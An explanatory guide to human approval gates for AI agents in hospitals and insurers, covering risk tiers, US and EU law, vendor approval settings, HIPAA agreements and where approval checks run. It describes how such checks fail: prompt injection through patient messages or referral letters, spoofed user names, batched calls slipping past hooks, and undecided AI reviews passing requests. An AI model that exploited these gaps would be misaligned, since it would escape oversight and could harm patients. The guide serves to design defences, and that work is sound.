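They also report that 23 of all 1,247 writes (1.84%) were escalated unnecessarily. If the software escalated about 228 writes (18.3%), roughly one escalation in ten was unnecessary. They don't report how many risky operations the rules failed to escalate, so the low rate of false alarms could mean the rules are lax. The software manages work orders for businesses with several brands and stores, and none of its risk factors concerns data sensitivity or physical harm. A hospital can borrow the idea of adjusting the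 risk rating for each call but shouldn't base its plans on these percentages.

A fixed trigger holds an action for approval whenever it meets a written condition, regardless of its other properties and without any calculation. AWS uses this approach when it calls for approval of actions that are "high-risk or irreversible", since either property is enough. It gives no numerical cut-offs and doesn't mention data sensitivity as a criterion.

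Stanford's guide to classifying agents, *Know Your Risks*, has both risk levels and a list of triggers. The levels are hard to apply to health data because an AI system that only reads PHI seems to meet criteria for all three, and meeting "any of the following" criteria is enough to qualify for a level. Read-only actions count as low risk, limited use of tools on PHI as moderate, and handling PHI as high. The guide doesn't say which level prevails, though the cautious choice is the highest.

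The list of triggers is clearer. Stanford asks for human approval of external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to systems of record. None of these triggers depends on how sensitive the data is. In the hospital example, the list would hold the reminders, the outgoing records and the medication changes for approval, a total of 460 calls a day. A strict reading of AWS's rule gives the same total, because nobody can recall a sent message.

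Most of those 460 calls are appointment reminders. Irreversibility is too common to be a good trigger by itself, since almost everything an agent sends is irreversible. The hospital can narrow the triggers by combining irreversibility with serious harm, and require approval when an action does any of the following:

- starts, stops or changes a patient's treatment
- sends identifiable records to anyone outside the hospital except the patient
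- would take the day's total above the number of patients the hospital planned for
- makes a decision that the law reserves for a person.

On an ordinary day, these conditions put 80 of the 2,000 calls on hold. The third condition counts patients over the whole day because an agent could otherwise stay under any limit by splitting a batch into single calls.

Fixed triggers cover only the actions somebody anticipated. For example, a rule that requires approval for changes to treatment doesn't, read literally, cover cancelling an appointment, but the cancellation could cause a patient to miss chemotherapy. Any use of a new tool should therefore require approval until someone has classified the tool.

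### Decisions the law reserves for people

The clearest legal limits apply to health insurers. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an unofficial copy of the state's law, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

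An insurer doesn't meet this standard if a clerk, or a doctor who hasn't opened the record, clicks "deny" on an agent's recommendation. The reviewer must be competent in the particular condition as well as licensed, so the insurer has to send requests to reviewers with the right expertise. The denial letter to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, who may then have to explain the decision to the provider.

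An agent that moves doubtful requests to the back of a queue may be delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, which SB 1120 bans, even if the agent never refuses a request. The law also limits how long the human decision can take, usually to five business days after the insurer has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat.

The law is less clear on whether an agent may approve requests by itself. SB 1120 allows ordinary staff to approve them, and its ban on AI decisions mentions only denials, delays and modifications. But it also states, with no exception for approvals, that only a licensed professional may determine medical necessity. An insurer that wants automatic approvals needs legal advice on that requirement. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization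 Management* (2025) repeats both rules without resolving the question. It also tells insurers to describe the use and oversight of these tools in their written procedures and to make the tools available for inspection.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect at the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim on grounds of medical necessity and each direct denial of prior authorization. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

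The Arizona law doesn't mention AI. An earlier version of the bill explicitly banned AI denials, but the Legislature dropped that ban. An agent can therefore gather the records and even recommend a denial, as a nurse or contractor could, but the medical director has to do the same work in each case. If the agent recommends 200 denials a day and the director spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 10 hours. The insurer would have to issue fewer denials or find a lawful way to share the work, and the bill's text doesn't provide for delegation.

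The California and Arizona laws require the reviewer to reach their own decision, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate normally just looks for a reason to object to what the agent proposes. The safest setting is to block the agent from issuing denials and let it prepare the file for a person to decide. An insurer that works in both states should also block delays and modifications, which California's law covers but Arizona's doesn't.

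In Europe, the main rules on human oversight of AI don't apply to hospitals yet. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and Annex I covers medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

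A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which probably affects many public hospitals. An agent's design may change often, so one that a private hospital buys in 2027 may not stay exempt.

When the requirements apply, they won't make a person approve every action. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's text on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them to a degree that matches the risk. Makers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the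 systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A nurse trained on over-reliance will probably still over-rely on the agent if given only eight seconds per request. The Article 26 duty to support reviewers is more useful to a hospital, since support can reasonably include time.

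Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions for decisions that use health data generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer's refusal to pay for surgery would very likely count as a significant effect, but an appointment reminder wouldn't.

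Adding a final human review doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose reviewers accept nearly every recommendation from an agent could face the same argument. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before they rely on an exception.

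US rules on clinical software, by contrast, regulate the product more than the decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software as a medical device, but federal law excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026.

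An agent that suggests a new dose to a doctor and shows its reasons could fit this exclusion. If the agent itself changes the dose, it does more than recommend, so its maker can't rely on the exclusion and may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The exclusion doesn't require hospitals to install an approval gate. But a hospital that turns off the approval step in a product sold as advisory may be using it in a way that neither the maker nor the FDA has assessed.

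Medicare's conditions for hospitals address orders more directly. Under 42 CFR 482.24, the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient's care, must promptly date, time and authenticate every order. "Promptly" can mean after a change takes effect, so the rule doesn't strictly require prior approval. But a practitioner must eventually sign for the change, and signing beforehand takes no longer and can prevent harm.

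### Tiers for the six tools

The triggers and the legal limits give the following starting settings for the hospital's agent.

| Tool | Tier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find an appointment slot | Run alone | It changes nothing and opens no patient's record |
| Read a medication list | Run alone | The user is already entitled to see it |
| Read a substance-use record | Run alone if software confirms the right to access, otherwise block | A reviewer would know no more than the software does |
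| Remind a patient | Run alone, with a fixed template and a daily limit | An error does little harm, and staff can check the template once |
| Send records to an outside clinic | Wait for approval | The hospital can't retrieve them |
| Change a medication order | Wait for a prescriber's approval | An error can kill |

The two most common tools, free-slot search and medication list lookup, are straightforward. The search returns times and rooms, and a doctor who asks for a medication list could have opened it without the agent. The main danger with the lookup is that the doctor acts on a list that belongs to the wrong patient or lacks a recent change. An approval step before the read wouldn't catch either error, because the reviewer would approve the request without seeing what came back. Displaying the patient's name and the time of the last update alongside the list is more useful.

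Reading a substance-use record is the hardest action to classify, since the record is the most sensitive thing the agent touches. Whether the agent may open it depends on facts such as the patient's consent and the user's role in the patient's care. A policy engine can check those facts on every call if they are in the hospital's systems. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees only "Dr Shah's agent requests access to a Part 2 record" can't supply them and will probably click approve. The hospital should block reads that fail the check and give the doctor a way to ask the addiction unit directly. It should also audit the reads that pass, because a doctor with legitimate access to the system could still open a neighbour's record out of curiosity.

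*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats lookups similarly. Its table of clinical actions requires no human approval for an agent to read health records, as long as the agent has its own identity and limited permissions. The table does require approval for every change to a medication list and every clinical order, and a clinician must sign off on each message an agent drafts for a patient. It has no row for sending records to another clinic.

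It makes sense for a person to approve each message the agent writes from scratch, since the agent might misstate a test result. A reminder that contains only a date, a time and an address doesn't need individual approval. Instead, someone should approve the template before launch and whenever it changes, which replaces 380 approvals a day with a handful a year. The template should leave out the clinic's name if it would reveal what the patient has. The hospital can set a daily limit of, say, 500 reminders, so that if a fault causes the agent to start messaging the entire patient list, the agent stops at the limit and waits for approval.

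At first, all outgoing records wait for a reviewer. A reviewer can check details that are difficult to check with software, such as whether "Dr Lee at Riverside" is the cardiologist in the referral or a dentist with the same name. Review adds little when a referral with a verified address is already on file, and the hospital may later decide to let the agent send those records without it. The agent should mark urgent transfers so that they don't wait behind routine ones. For substance-use records, the software should check the patient's consent and attach the required notice before the request reaches a reviewer.

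Medication changes go to someone with authority to prescribe for that patient, not to a shared queue where whoever is free approves the next request. Pan and Hou's system saves the details of each request so that it runs exactly what the reviewer approved and the agent can't alter it afterwards. Hospitals also need to guard against changes in the patient's condition while a request waits. For example, an agent might request a potassium supplement at six, and a doctor might approve it at nine without seeing a blood test from eight that showed the patient's potassium was already too high. The software should check for new results just before it changes the order, and ask for approval again if it finds any that matter.

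None of the six tools belongs in the notify tier, because each either changes nothing, does too little harm to need a notice, or can do harm that a notice would come too late to prevent. If the hospital later lets the agent book the slots it finds, that action would suit the tier, because the clinic's receptionist would get a notice of each booking and could cancel a wrong one days before the appointment.

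## What current agent platforms let an administrator set

The hospital in the example now has a tier for each of its six tools and needs a platform that can apply them. Most platforms let an administrator require approval for a particular tool, or for any action that changes data. They don't have a setting for how badly a mistake could hurt a patient, so the hospital has to translate its tiers into these less precise settings. Vendors also change the settings often, so a description written months ago may already be wrong.

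### Approval by tool, and by read or write

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, was still in beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists three settings for a tool. With `always_allow`, calls run immediately. With `always_ask`, the session pauses until someone allows or refuses the call. With `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each call and determines what happens to it. Whoever configures the agent can choose one setting for a set of tools, override it for individual tools, or disable a tool.

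Built-in tools, including the one that runs system commands, default to `always_allow`. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol default to `always_ask`, so that a tool somebody later adds to an outside server can't run without approval.

If the hospital connected all six of its tools through the protocol and kept the default, staff would have to approve all 2,000 calls a day. If it built the tools into its own application instead, Anthropic's policies wouldn't apply to them, and no call would wait for approval unless the hospital's software held it. A programmer could therefore remove a tool's approval step by moving it from the protocol into the application, without changing any setting.

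A policy change affects only new sessions, because running sessions keep the configuration they started with. An administrator who tightens a policy after an incident should also close any open sessions.

OpenAI separates reads from writes for its workspace agents, which staff build and share inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, as of late October 2026, an agent asks for approval by default before it writes to a connected app. For some apps, the agent's builder can switch writes to "Never ask" or choose a custom setting for particular actions.

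In the example, OpenAI's default would hold the same 460 calls a day as Stanford's triggers. With very little work, an administrator could create a custom setting that lets the reminders through and holds only the 80 calls the hospital wants held.

The weakness of OpenAI's approval settings is that builders control them, while administrators control which apps and actions are available (*Workspace agents security overview*, April 2026). OpenAI's role controls cover who may run, build and publish agents, but not who may choose "Never ask". An administrator who doesn't trust builders to make that choice can turn off an app's write actions for the whole workspace, if the app supports this. That would also block medication changes that a doctor would have approved.

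Builders can also limit what an agent may ask an app to do. The builder describes the limit in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before adding it. A rule might allow emails only to addresses at one domain, which would suit a hospital that sends records to a few known clinics. Administrators can set similar limits for the whole workspace.

Constraints don't filter the data an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email containing that word. Similarly, a rule against searching for "methadone" wouldn't stop a search for "Ms Reyes" from returning her letter from the addiction unit. To keep that letter away from an agent, the hospital has to limit what the connected account can open.

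Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents and automated workflows. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a switch that requires approval before a chosen agent can use a chosen tool. The agent pauses and shows the proposed action, and a person can approve the call, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or deny the call. The check works independently of the agent's instructions, which is valuable because a model can fail to follow an instruction such as "always ask before sending".

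Microsoft listed the switch as "in development" on 1 September 2026, with general release planned for the same month, although the entry also describes the feature as available "now". A hospital should confirm that the switch exists in its own account before designing anything that depends on it. It should also tell doctors not to approve medication changes for a whole session, because that approval might also cover the next patient's dose.

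Copilot Studio has a simpler setting, "Ask the end user before running", for workflows that an agent uses as tools. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends it for sensitive or regulated domains. It is a sensible precaution, but the only person who approves the run is the one already using the agent.

Creatio, which sells software for running business processes, also lets an administrator require approval for specific tools. The administrator lists the tools in a policy that can cover a single agent or every agent in the organisation, according to Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*. An organisation-wide policy would be useful in a hospital, where a nurse might build a second agent with the same medication tool and forget to require approval.

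Gravity, from the health-software company Innovaccer, is made for health systems. Innovaccer claims that customers can add human review at every step of a workflow and choose how much autonomy each workflow has. It suggests supervision for high-risk clinical decisions and full autonomy for routine administration. It also claims that one large, unnamed non-profit organisation cut the time to process a prior authorization from 43 minutes to under 3, with people reviewing only the exceptions. Innovaccer doesn't report what counted as an exception or how many of the unreviewed requests contained errors, and a buyer would need to know both to judge whether the review was adequate.

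### When software makes the decision

Under Anthropic's `auto` setting, the server evaluates each call based on the tool, the details of the call, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. Calls it classifies as safe run. It denies calls it classifies as high-risk, and the agent receives an error message and carries on. If it can't classify a call either way, the session pauses for a person. The event log records the outcome of each call, so a customer can count the denials.

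This differs from the tiers because a person sees the uncertain calls but not the riskiest ones. The customer's application can't override a denial either. If an emergency department in another city needed a patient's records and the server judged the transfer high-risk, no doctor at the hospital could approve it in that session. Tools for urgent work are better set to `always_ask`, as long as somebody is available to answer.

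The `auto` setting also needs care when patients can talk to the agent. The server treats messages in the user's channel as the customer's own wishes, so they can lead it to allow a call it would otherwise deny. If the hospital passes a patient's message straight into that channel, a stranger posing as a patient can ask for records to be sent to a new address, and the server will treat the request as the hospital's own. Anthropic advises customers to use `always_ask` for any tool they wouldn't let such a user run without review.

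Anthropic is making automated checks the default in its own apps. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, would use them by default on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic defends the change partly with a study in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

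Enterprise customers are on a slower schedule. In August, they had to opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In its October update, Anthropic still described the change as upcoming and promised to email enterprise administrators first. Before then, administrators can use Claude Code's managed settings to set a default for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

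The check in Claude Code looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The check's criteria make sense for programming, but a tenfold error in a dose may meet none of them, because the agent edits one field in the hospital's own record and software can change it back. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and a medication order surely deserves as much caution.

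Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes multistage workflows that combine human reviewers, AI reviewers and conditions. The builder writes criteria for the AI stage, and a model approves or rejects each request and gives reasons. In Microsoft's example, a model screens expense claims first. Claims above $5,000 then go to a manager, while smaller claims that the model approved need no further review.

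The default is dangerous when the model can't reach a decision, because the request continues to the next stage just as it would after an approval. In the expense example, an undecided $400 claim would apparently pass the $5,000 check and end as approved, even though neither the model nor a person had approved it. A hospital that used this design for outgoing records could send out a file because the model couldn't read a blurred referral. Putting a human stage directly after each AI stage fixes this. Microsoft also recommends human stages for highly sensitive decisions, such as legal or compliance matters.

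AI stages were still in preview in March 2026, and Microsoft doesn't intend preview features for production use. Microsoft had postponed their general release, originally due in October 2025, without setting a new date, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio. Hospitals should use AI stages only for testing, not on real requests.

### Who can answer a request

OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval during the run, so the person running the agent would normally answer. If a receptionist is running it, a request to approve a dose change would go to them instead of a prescriber.

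The hospital can still prevent the dose change through the connected account. OpenAI lets the builder choose whether each person signs in to an app with their own account or everyone shares one that belongs to the agent. Individual accounts are much safer for medication orders because the hospital's prescribing system can refuse the change even after the receptionist approves it. A shared account would give her the agent's permissions, which presumably include changing doses.

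Claude Managed Agents leaves the choice of reviewer to the customer's software, which sends back the identifier of the tool call, a decision to allow or deny the call, and an optional explanation for a denial. A hospital could send medication changes to a doctor and outgoing records to the medical records office, but it would have to build the routing, check each reviewer's authority and record who answered. The session waits indefinitely for a reply, so the hospital would also have to set its own deadlines.

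Copilot Studio's planned switch shows its requests in the channel where people use the agent, such as a Teams chat. The product's multistage approvals are more flexible. A builder can name the approvers for each stage and choose whether one response is enough or everyone must respond. Approvers can reply in Teams, in Outlook or on the Power Automate website. The workflow fails if the same person approves at two stages, which could happen at a small clinic when its only pharmacist is covering for the manager.

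Copilot Studio can also ask a person for information instead of permission. A request for information pauses the workflow and emails a form to named reviewers. According to Microsoft, the form can ask for text, numbers, dates or a choice from a list, and the workflow continues with the first response. This suits a question like the one about the two doctors named Lee. A busy reviewer can easily click "approve" on a yes-or-no request, but has to choose when the form lists both doctors. Because the first person to respond may not know the answer, the list of reviewers should be short. The feature's preview dates to November 2025, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*.

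In Creatio, the approval policy sets who reviews a request. The default is "Delegated approval", but an administrator can choose self-confirmation instead, which asks the person chatting with the agent to approve the request. If the reviewer denies the request or doesn't respond in time, the agent receives a refusal. Of these products, Creatio's default comes closest to what a hospital needs for medication changes, though the hospital would still have to make sure the delegate is an on-duty prescriber.

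### Business associate agreements

These settings matter only if the platform is allowed to handle protected health information (PHI). HIPAA requires a hospital or insurer to have a business associate agreement (BAA) with any supplier that handles PHI on its behalf. In the BAA, the supplier accepts legal duties to protect the data and report breaches. "HIPAA eligible" generally means that the maker will sign a BAA for the product, but the agreement often covers only some of the product's features.

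Anthropic lists every part of Claude Managed Agents as not eligible for HIPAA use, so the hospital can't use it to read medication lists or change orders, whatever permission policies it sets. The hospital could use the service to search for free appointment slots only if staff never typed a patient's name into the request, which is hard to guarantee.

Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists the Messages API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the Claude models, as a covered service. A hospital can build an agent that handles PHI on this API under a BAA, but it cannot use the ready-made permission policies of Managed Agents, which the BAA does not cover. The hospital's own software must run the tools and hold the calls that need approval.

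For Claude Enterprise, a BAA takes effect only after the organisation's primary owner turns on HIPAA compliance in the settings and accepts the agreement. It doesn't cover connectors, which link Claude to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, so the hospital needs a suitable agreement with whoever runs each connected service. Connectors stay off until an owner enables them. But staff can connect local tool servers on their own computers unless the organisation's settings prevent it, and the BAA doesn't cover those servers either.

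An administrator should check business associate agreement (BAA) coverage and approval settings separately, because neither implies the other. Anthropic's BAA covers a Claude Code mode that bypasses permission prompts, but it doesn't cover an email connector, even if a person approves every message. Anthropic states that coverage means only that the agreement applies, and that each organisation must decide whether to allow a feature.

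OpenAI's workspace agents are HIPAA eligible in certain products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare and a version of ChatGPT Enterprise with a "regulated workspace". As of about 10 November 2026, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* covers building, running, sharing and publishing these agents, but excludes sharing agents that use agent-owned connections (the shared accounts described earlier).

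Because of this exclusion, the BAA probably doesn't cover an agent that a hospital puts in a ward's Slack channel and connects to patient records. An agent in Slack, the workplace chat service, has to use shared connections for all its apps. OpenAI also excludes scheduled tasks triggered by activity in a connected app, so a task that reacts to each incoming email shouldn't handle PHI. OpenAI turns the excluded features off by default in eligible workspaces, but an administrator can turn them on, and nothing in the approval settings would then keep PHI out of them.

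### The settings compared

The table covers the settings that matter most for the hospital's tiers. The entries for Gravity rest on Innovaccer's marketing.

| Platform and date | What triggers approval | Who can answer | Reads by default | Writes by default | Can a data label trigger approval? | HIPAA eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | The tool, or an unclear result under `auto` | Anyone the customer's software allows | Built-in tools run, external tools wait | Same as reads | No ready-made setting | Not eligible |
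| OpenAI workspace agents, October to November 2026 | A write to a connected app | Normally the person running the agent | Run | Wait | No ready-made setting | Eligible in certain workspaces, with exclusions |
| Copilot Studio, March to September 2026 | The tool (in development on 1 September) or a workflow stage (preview) | The agent's user, or named approvers in a workflow | Run unless the builder adds approval | Same as reads | Only in a workflow the customer builds | Confirm in the contract with Microsoft |
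| Creatio | The tool | A delegate by default, or the agent's user | Run unless a policy lists the tool | Same as reads | Policies list tools, not labels | Confirm with Creatio |
| Innovaccer Gravity (vendor's claims) | A step in a workflow | Confirm with Innovaccer | Depends on the workflow | Depends on the workflow | Confirm with Innovaccer | Ask for the BAA |

Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow also sell agent platforms. A hospital considering one can turn the column headings into questions for the vendor, and should ask to see each answer working in a trial account. Presenters are most likely to skip "Who can answer" in a sales demonstration, because they usually play both the user and the reviewer.

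### Approval by data sensitivity

The ready-made approval settings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft depend on the tool, on whether the action writes data, or on an automated judgement. They don't let an administrator require approval for everything that carries a chosen sensitivity label.

Products that do use labels mostly block or permit. Microsoft says its data-loss rules offer only two actions for agents, "block" and "audit". They can stop an agent from sending a restricted letter or log that it did so, but they can't hold the letter for a privacy officer to review. Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio, has separate data policies that permit or restrict whole connectors. Microsoft evaluates these policies when someone edits and saves a workflow or changes a policy. No patient's record is involved at that point, so the result can't depend on how sensitive the record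 is.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude Code are partial exceptions. ChatGPT has an "Allow low-risk actions" setting for connected apps, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sharing sensitive health information as an example of an action that may need additional review. Workspace agents have their own approval settings, so a hospital can't assume that they treat health information the same way. Anthropic's check in Claude Code also has rules about where sensitive information may go. In both products, sensitivity can affect the outcome, but the maker's software judges it from the request. A hospital can't set either product to send every record with a particular tag to its privacy officer.

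Another possible exception is Power Automate, Microsoft's automation product, though the evidence is second-hand. Collab365's *Microsoft makes Power Automate the official approval layer for AI agents*, a short briefing for Microsoft users, reports new guidance from Microsoft on agents that try to reach sensitive data. A Power Automate workflow would check the request and then allow it, deny it, mask the sensitive parts or ask a person. Approval would then depend on how sensitive the data is, but the customer would have to build the workflow and decide what counts as sensitive.

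So the customer has to assemble this kind of approval. This hardly matters for the hospital's starting tiers, because the hospital can hold all 80 calls that need approval by choosing two tools. The gaps in other triggers are more serious. For example, the approval settings have no field for the number of patients messaged in a day, so the limit of 500 reminders would have to be built into the reminder tool.

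Labels become useful when the hospital wants to relax its review requirement. Suppose that after some months it decides to let the agent send ordinary records to verified clinics without review, but still wants a person to check specially protected ones. If 5 of the 50 records sent each day are specially protected, a setting that uses labels would reduce approvals from 50 a day to 5. A setting based only on which tool the agent uses would have to require approval for all 50 or none.

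One solution is to replace the sending tool with two. The first sends only records tagged "normal" for confidentiality, and the second sends everything else. The administrator lets the first run without approval and requires approval for the second. The first tool must check the tag itself and refuse any restricted or untagged record, so an agent that chooses the wrong tool gets an error instead of leaking a record. This should work on any platform that can set approval separately for each tool, and it doesn't depend on the agent understanding privacy law.

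A workflow can do the same job with a single tool. In Copilot Studio's multistage approvals, conditions can test text, numbers or yes-or-no values. The hospital's workflow could look up the record's tag, pass it to the approval as text, and send anything not tagged "normal" to a named reviewer. The feature was still in preview in March 2026, so splitting the tool is safer for now.

The workflow can also check the user's permissions. Microsoft describes a design in which the agent passes the user's name and the intended action to a Power Automate workflow, which looks up the user's roles in the organisation's directory and stops the request if those roles don't permit the action. Because the name comes from the agent, a planted instruction could make the agent give a consultant's name when the user is a receptionist, and the workflow would then check the wrong person's roles. It would be better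 for the workflow to take the name from the user's signed-in session.

These settings depend on correct tags, and many records won't have a tag. Before launch, someone should send a test record from each class, and one with no tag, to a dummy address and check which ones reach a reviewer.

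## Where the approval check runs and how it fails

When an administrator sets a tool to wait for approval, software has to stop the call, ask someone for approval and act on the answer. A hospital that builds its own agent has to decide where that software runs, which affects who can approve a request and how a call might get past the check.

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences* builds the check in four ways for an agent that works with patient records. The agent can look up a patient's name without approval. It needs approval to read vital signs or medical conditions, and a supervisor outside the conversation must approve a discharge. Treating the name as low-risk is reasonable in a general hospital but not in an addiction clinic, where finding a name in the system reveals that the person is a patient there.

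### What a prompt adds for a physician

In one version of the demonstration, the tool rejects requests from anyone who isn't a physician, then prompts the physician to authorize the read, so a doctor who requests a patient's vitals has to confirm her own request. AWS justifies such prompts by claiming that PHI requires explicit authorization before access, but HIPAA has no such general rule.

The role check is useful because it keeps out receptionists. The prompt adds much less because the person who made the request also answers it, so a doctor who wants to read a neighbour's record can click yes.

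The approval prompt can help the doctor catch a read they didn't ask for. An instruction planted in a referral letter might lead the agent to open another patient's record, or the agent might confuse two patients with the same surname. But AWS's prompt identifies the patient only by an ID, which few doctors would recognise. A name and date of birth would help more. Better still, software could compare the patient in the request with the chart the doctor has open, and request approval only when they differ.

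Asking for approval every time would mean 640 prompts a day at the example hospital for medication lists and substance-use records alone. AWS warns in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that relying on human approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue.

The role check would refuse the nurse who measured the vitals, yet it lets any physician ask for any patient's record. A hospital should check whether the user is involved in the patient's care.

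### Four places to put the check

AWS puts the check in the agent's own loop, inside each tool, in a separate workflow, or on the server that hosts the tools.

| Where the check runs | Who can approve | While the request waits | What the sample records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's loop | Whoever is using the agent | The agent stops, but other calls in the same batch may run | Only a "trust" answer, in the session's data |
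| Inside the tool | A physician who is using the agent | Same as above | Same as above |
| Separate workflow | An outside supervisor | The agent can do other work | The workflow's full history |
| Tool server | Whoever is using the agent | The tool call stays open (newer versions of the protocol end it and retry) | No approval log |

The check in the agent's loop uses a hook, a function that the agent toolkit calls at a fixed point, here just before a tool runs. The hook looks for the tool's name on a list of sensitive tools. If the name is there, the toolkit stops the agent and the application asks the user for approval. The user can answer yes, no or "trust", and any other answer counts as no. One hook can cover many tools without changes to any of them, but a sensitive tool missing from the list runs without approval. Listing the exempt tools instead is safer, and the ready-made handler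 in Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl* does this.

A model can request several tools at once, and a hook that stops one call doesn't necessarily stop the others. In the Python version of Strands Agents, the rest of the batch still runs. If the agent requests a dose change and a message telling the patient about it, the message can go out before a doctor refuses the change. The toolkit has another hook that pauses the whole batch, and a hospital should use it when calls depend on each other.

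A check inside the tool can follow rules specific to that tool. The vitals tool could accept nurses, for example, while the tool for psychiatric notes accepts only the treating team. But every programmer has to remember to include the check, and an auditor has to read every tool to find out whether they did.

For discharges, AWS starts a workflow in Step Functions, its service for running a process as a series of recorded steps. The workflow emails a supervisor, and the agent tells the user that the request is waiting. This is the only one of the four constructions where someone other than the agent's user decides, so it suits outgoing records best. Emails get forwarded, so the approval page should require the supervisor to sign in. The hospital should also prevent the agent from writing "discharged" in the chart while the request is pending.

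In the remaining construction, the tool server requests approval through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), using a feature called elicitation. The server sends a question to the client, the application the person is using, and the client returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Cancel" means the person gave no explicit answer, perhaps because they closed the window. AWS's code correctly withholds the record unless the answer is "accept". The agent doesn't need a list of which tools require approval, so the server's owner can update that list without changing the agent.

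AWS's version of elicitation depends on a pattern that MCP has since dropped. The original call used to stay active while the user answered, as Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. Under the MCP version of 28 July 2026, the server ends the call by replying that it needs more input, and the client sends the call again with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes this as a breaking change, so a hospital that copies the AWS demonstration should check which MCP version its software uses.

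The server can't verify from an "accept" that a person clicked anything, because the protocol lets the client design the prompt. For important approvals, the server can instead send the user to a web page where it can check who has signed in. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), "accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page. A tool that treated it as approval could release a record before the doctor had read the question.

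### A policy engine outside the agent

AgentCore Policy, part of AWS's platform for running agents, moves the check into a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway tests each tool call against written rules, then passes it on or refuses it. The rules stay the same even if a planted instruction changes the model's tool calls. AWS argues that checks written into agents and tools are more robust than instructions to a model, but hard to audit when they are scattered across many services.

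Administrators can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language. A call goes through only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, so an engine with no rules denies every call, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. A rule can test the call's inputs, which the model writes, and the user's role, which comes from a login the model can't alter.

Cedar is simple enough for software to work out the effect of a rule on every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, a shop bans bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then limits the ban to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 units, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analysis shows that the new rules are more permissive. A hospital could easily make the same mistake when it edits the exceptions to a rule about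 releasing records.

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so its rules can't check whether anyone approved the call earlier. AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to fill this gap. Dogwood accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions about earlier calls in the same session, such as whether an approval came back within the past hour. However, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), rules that use these conditions lose Cedar's formal analysis, so the hospital has to rely on testing.

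A policy engine can only permit or refuse a call. When a call needs approval, another tool has to ask a person, and the engine then checks that the answer is on record. The engine also can't edit a call, so it can refuse to send a file that contains addiction notes, but it can't remove the notes and send the rest.

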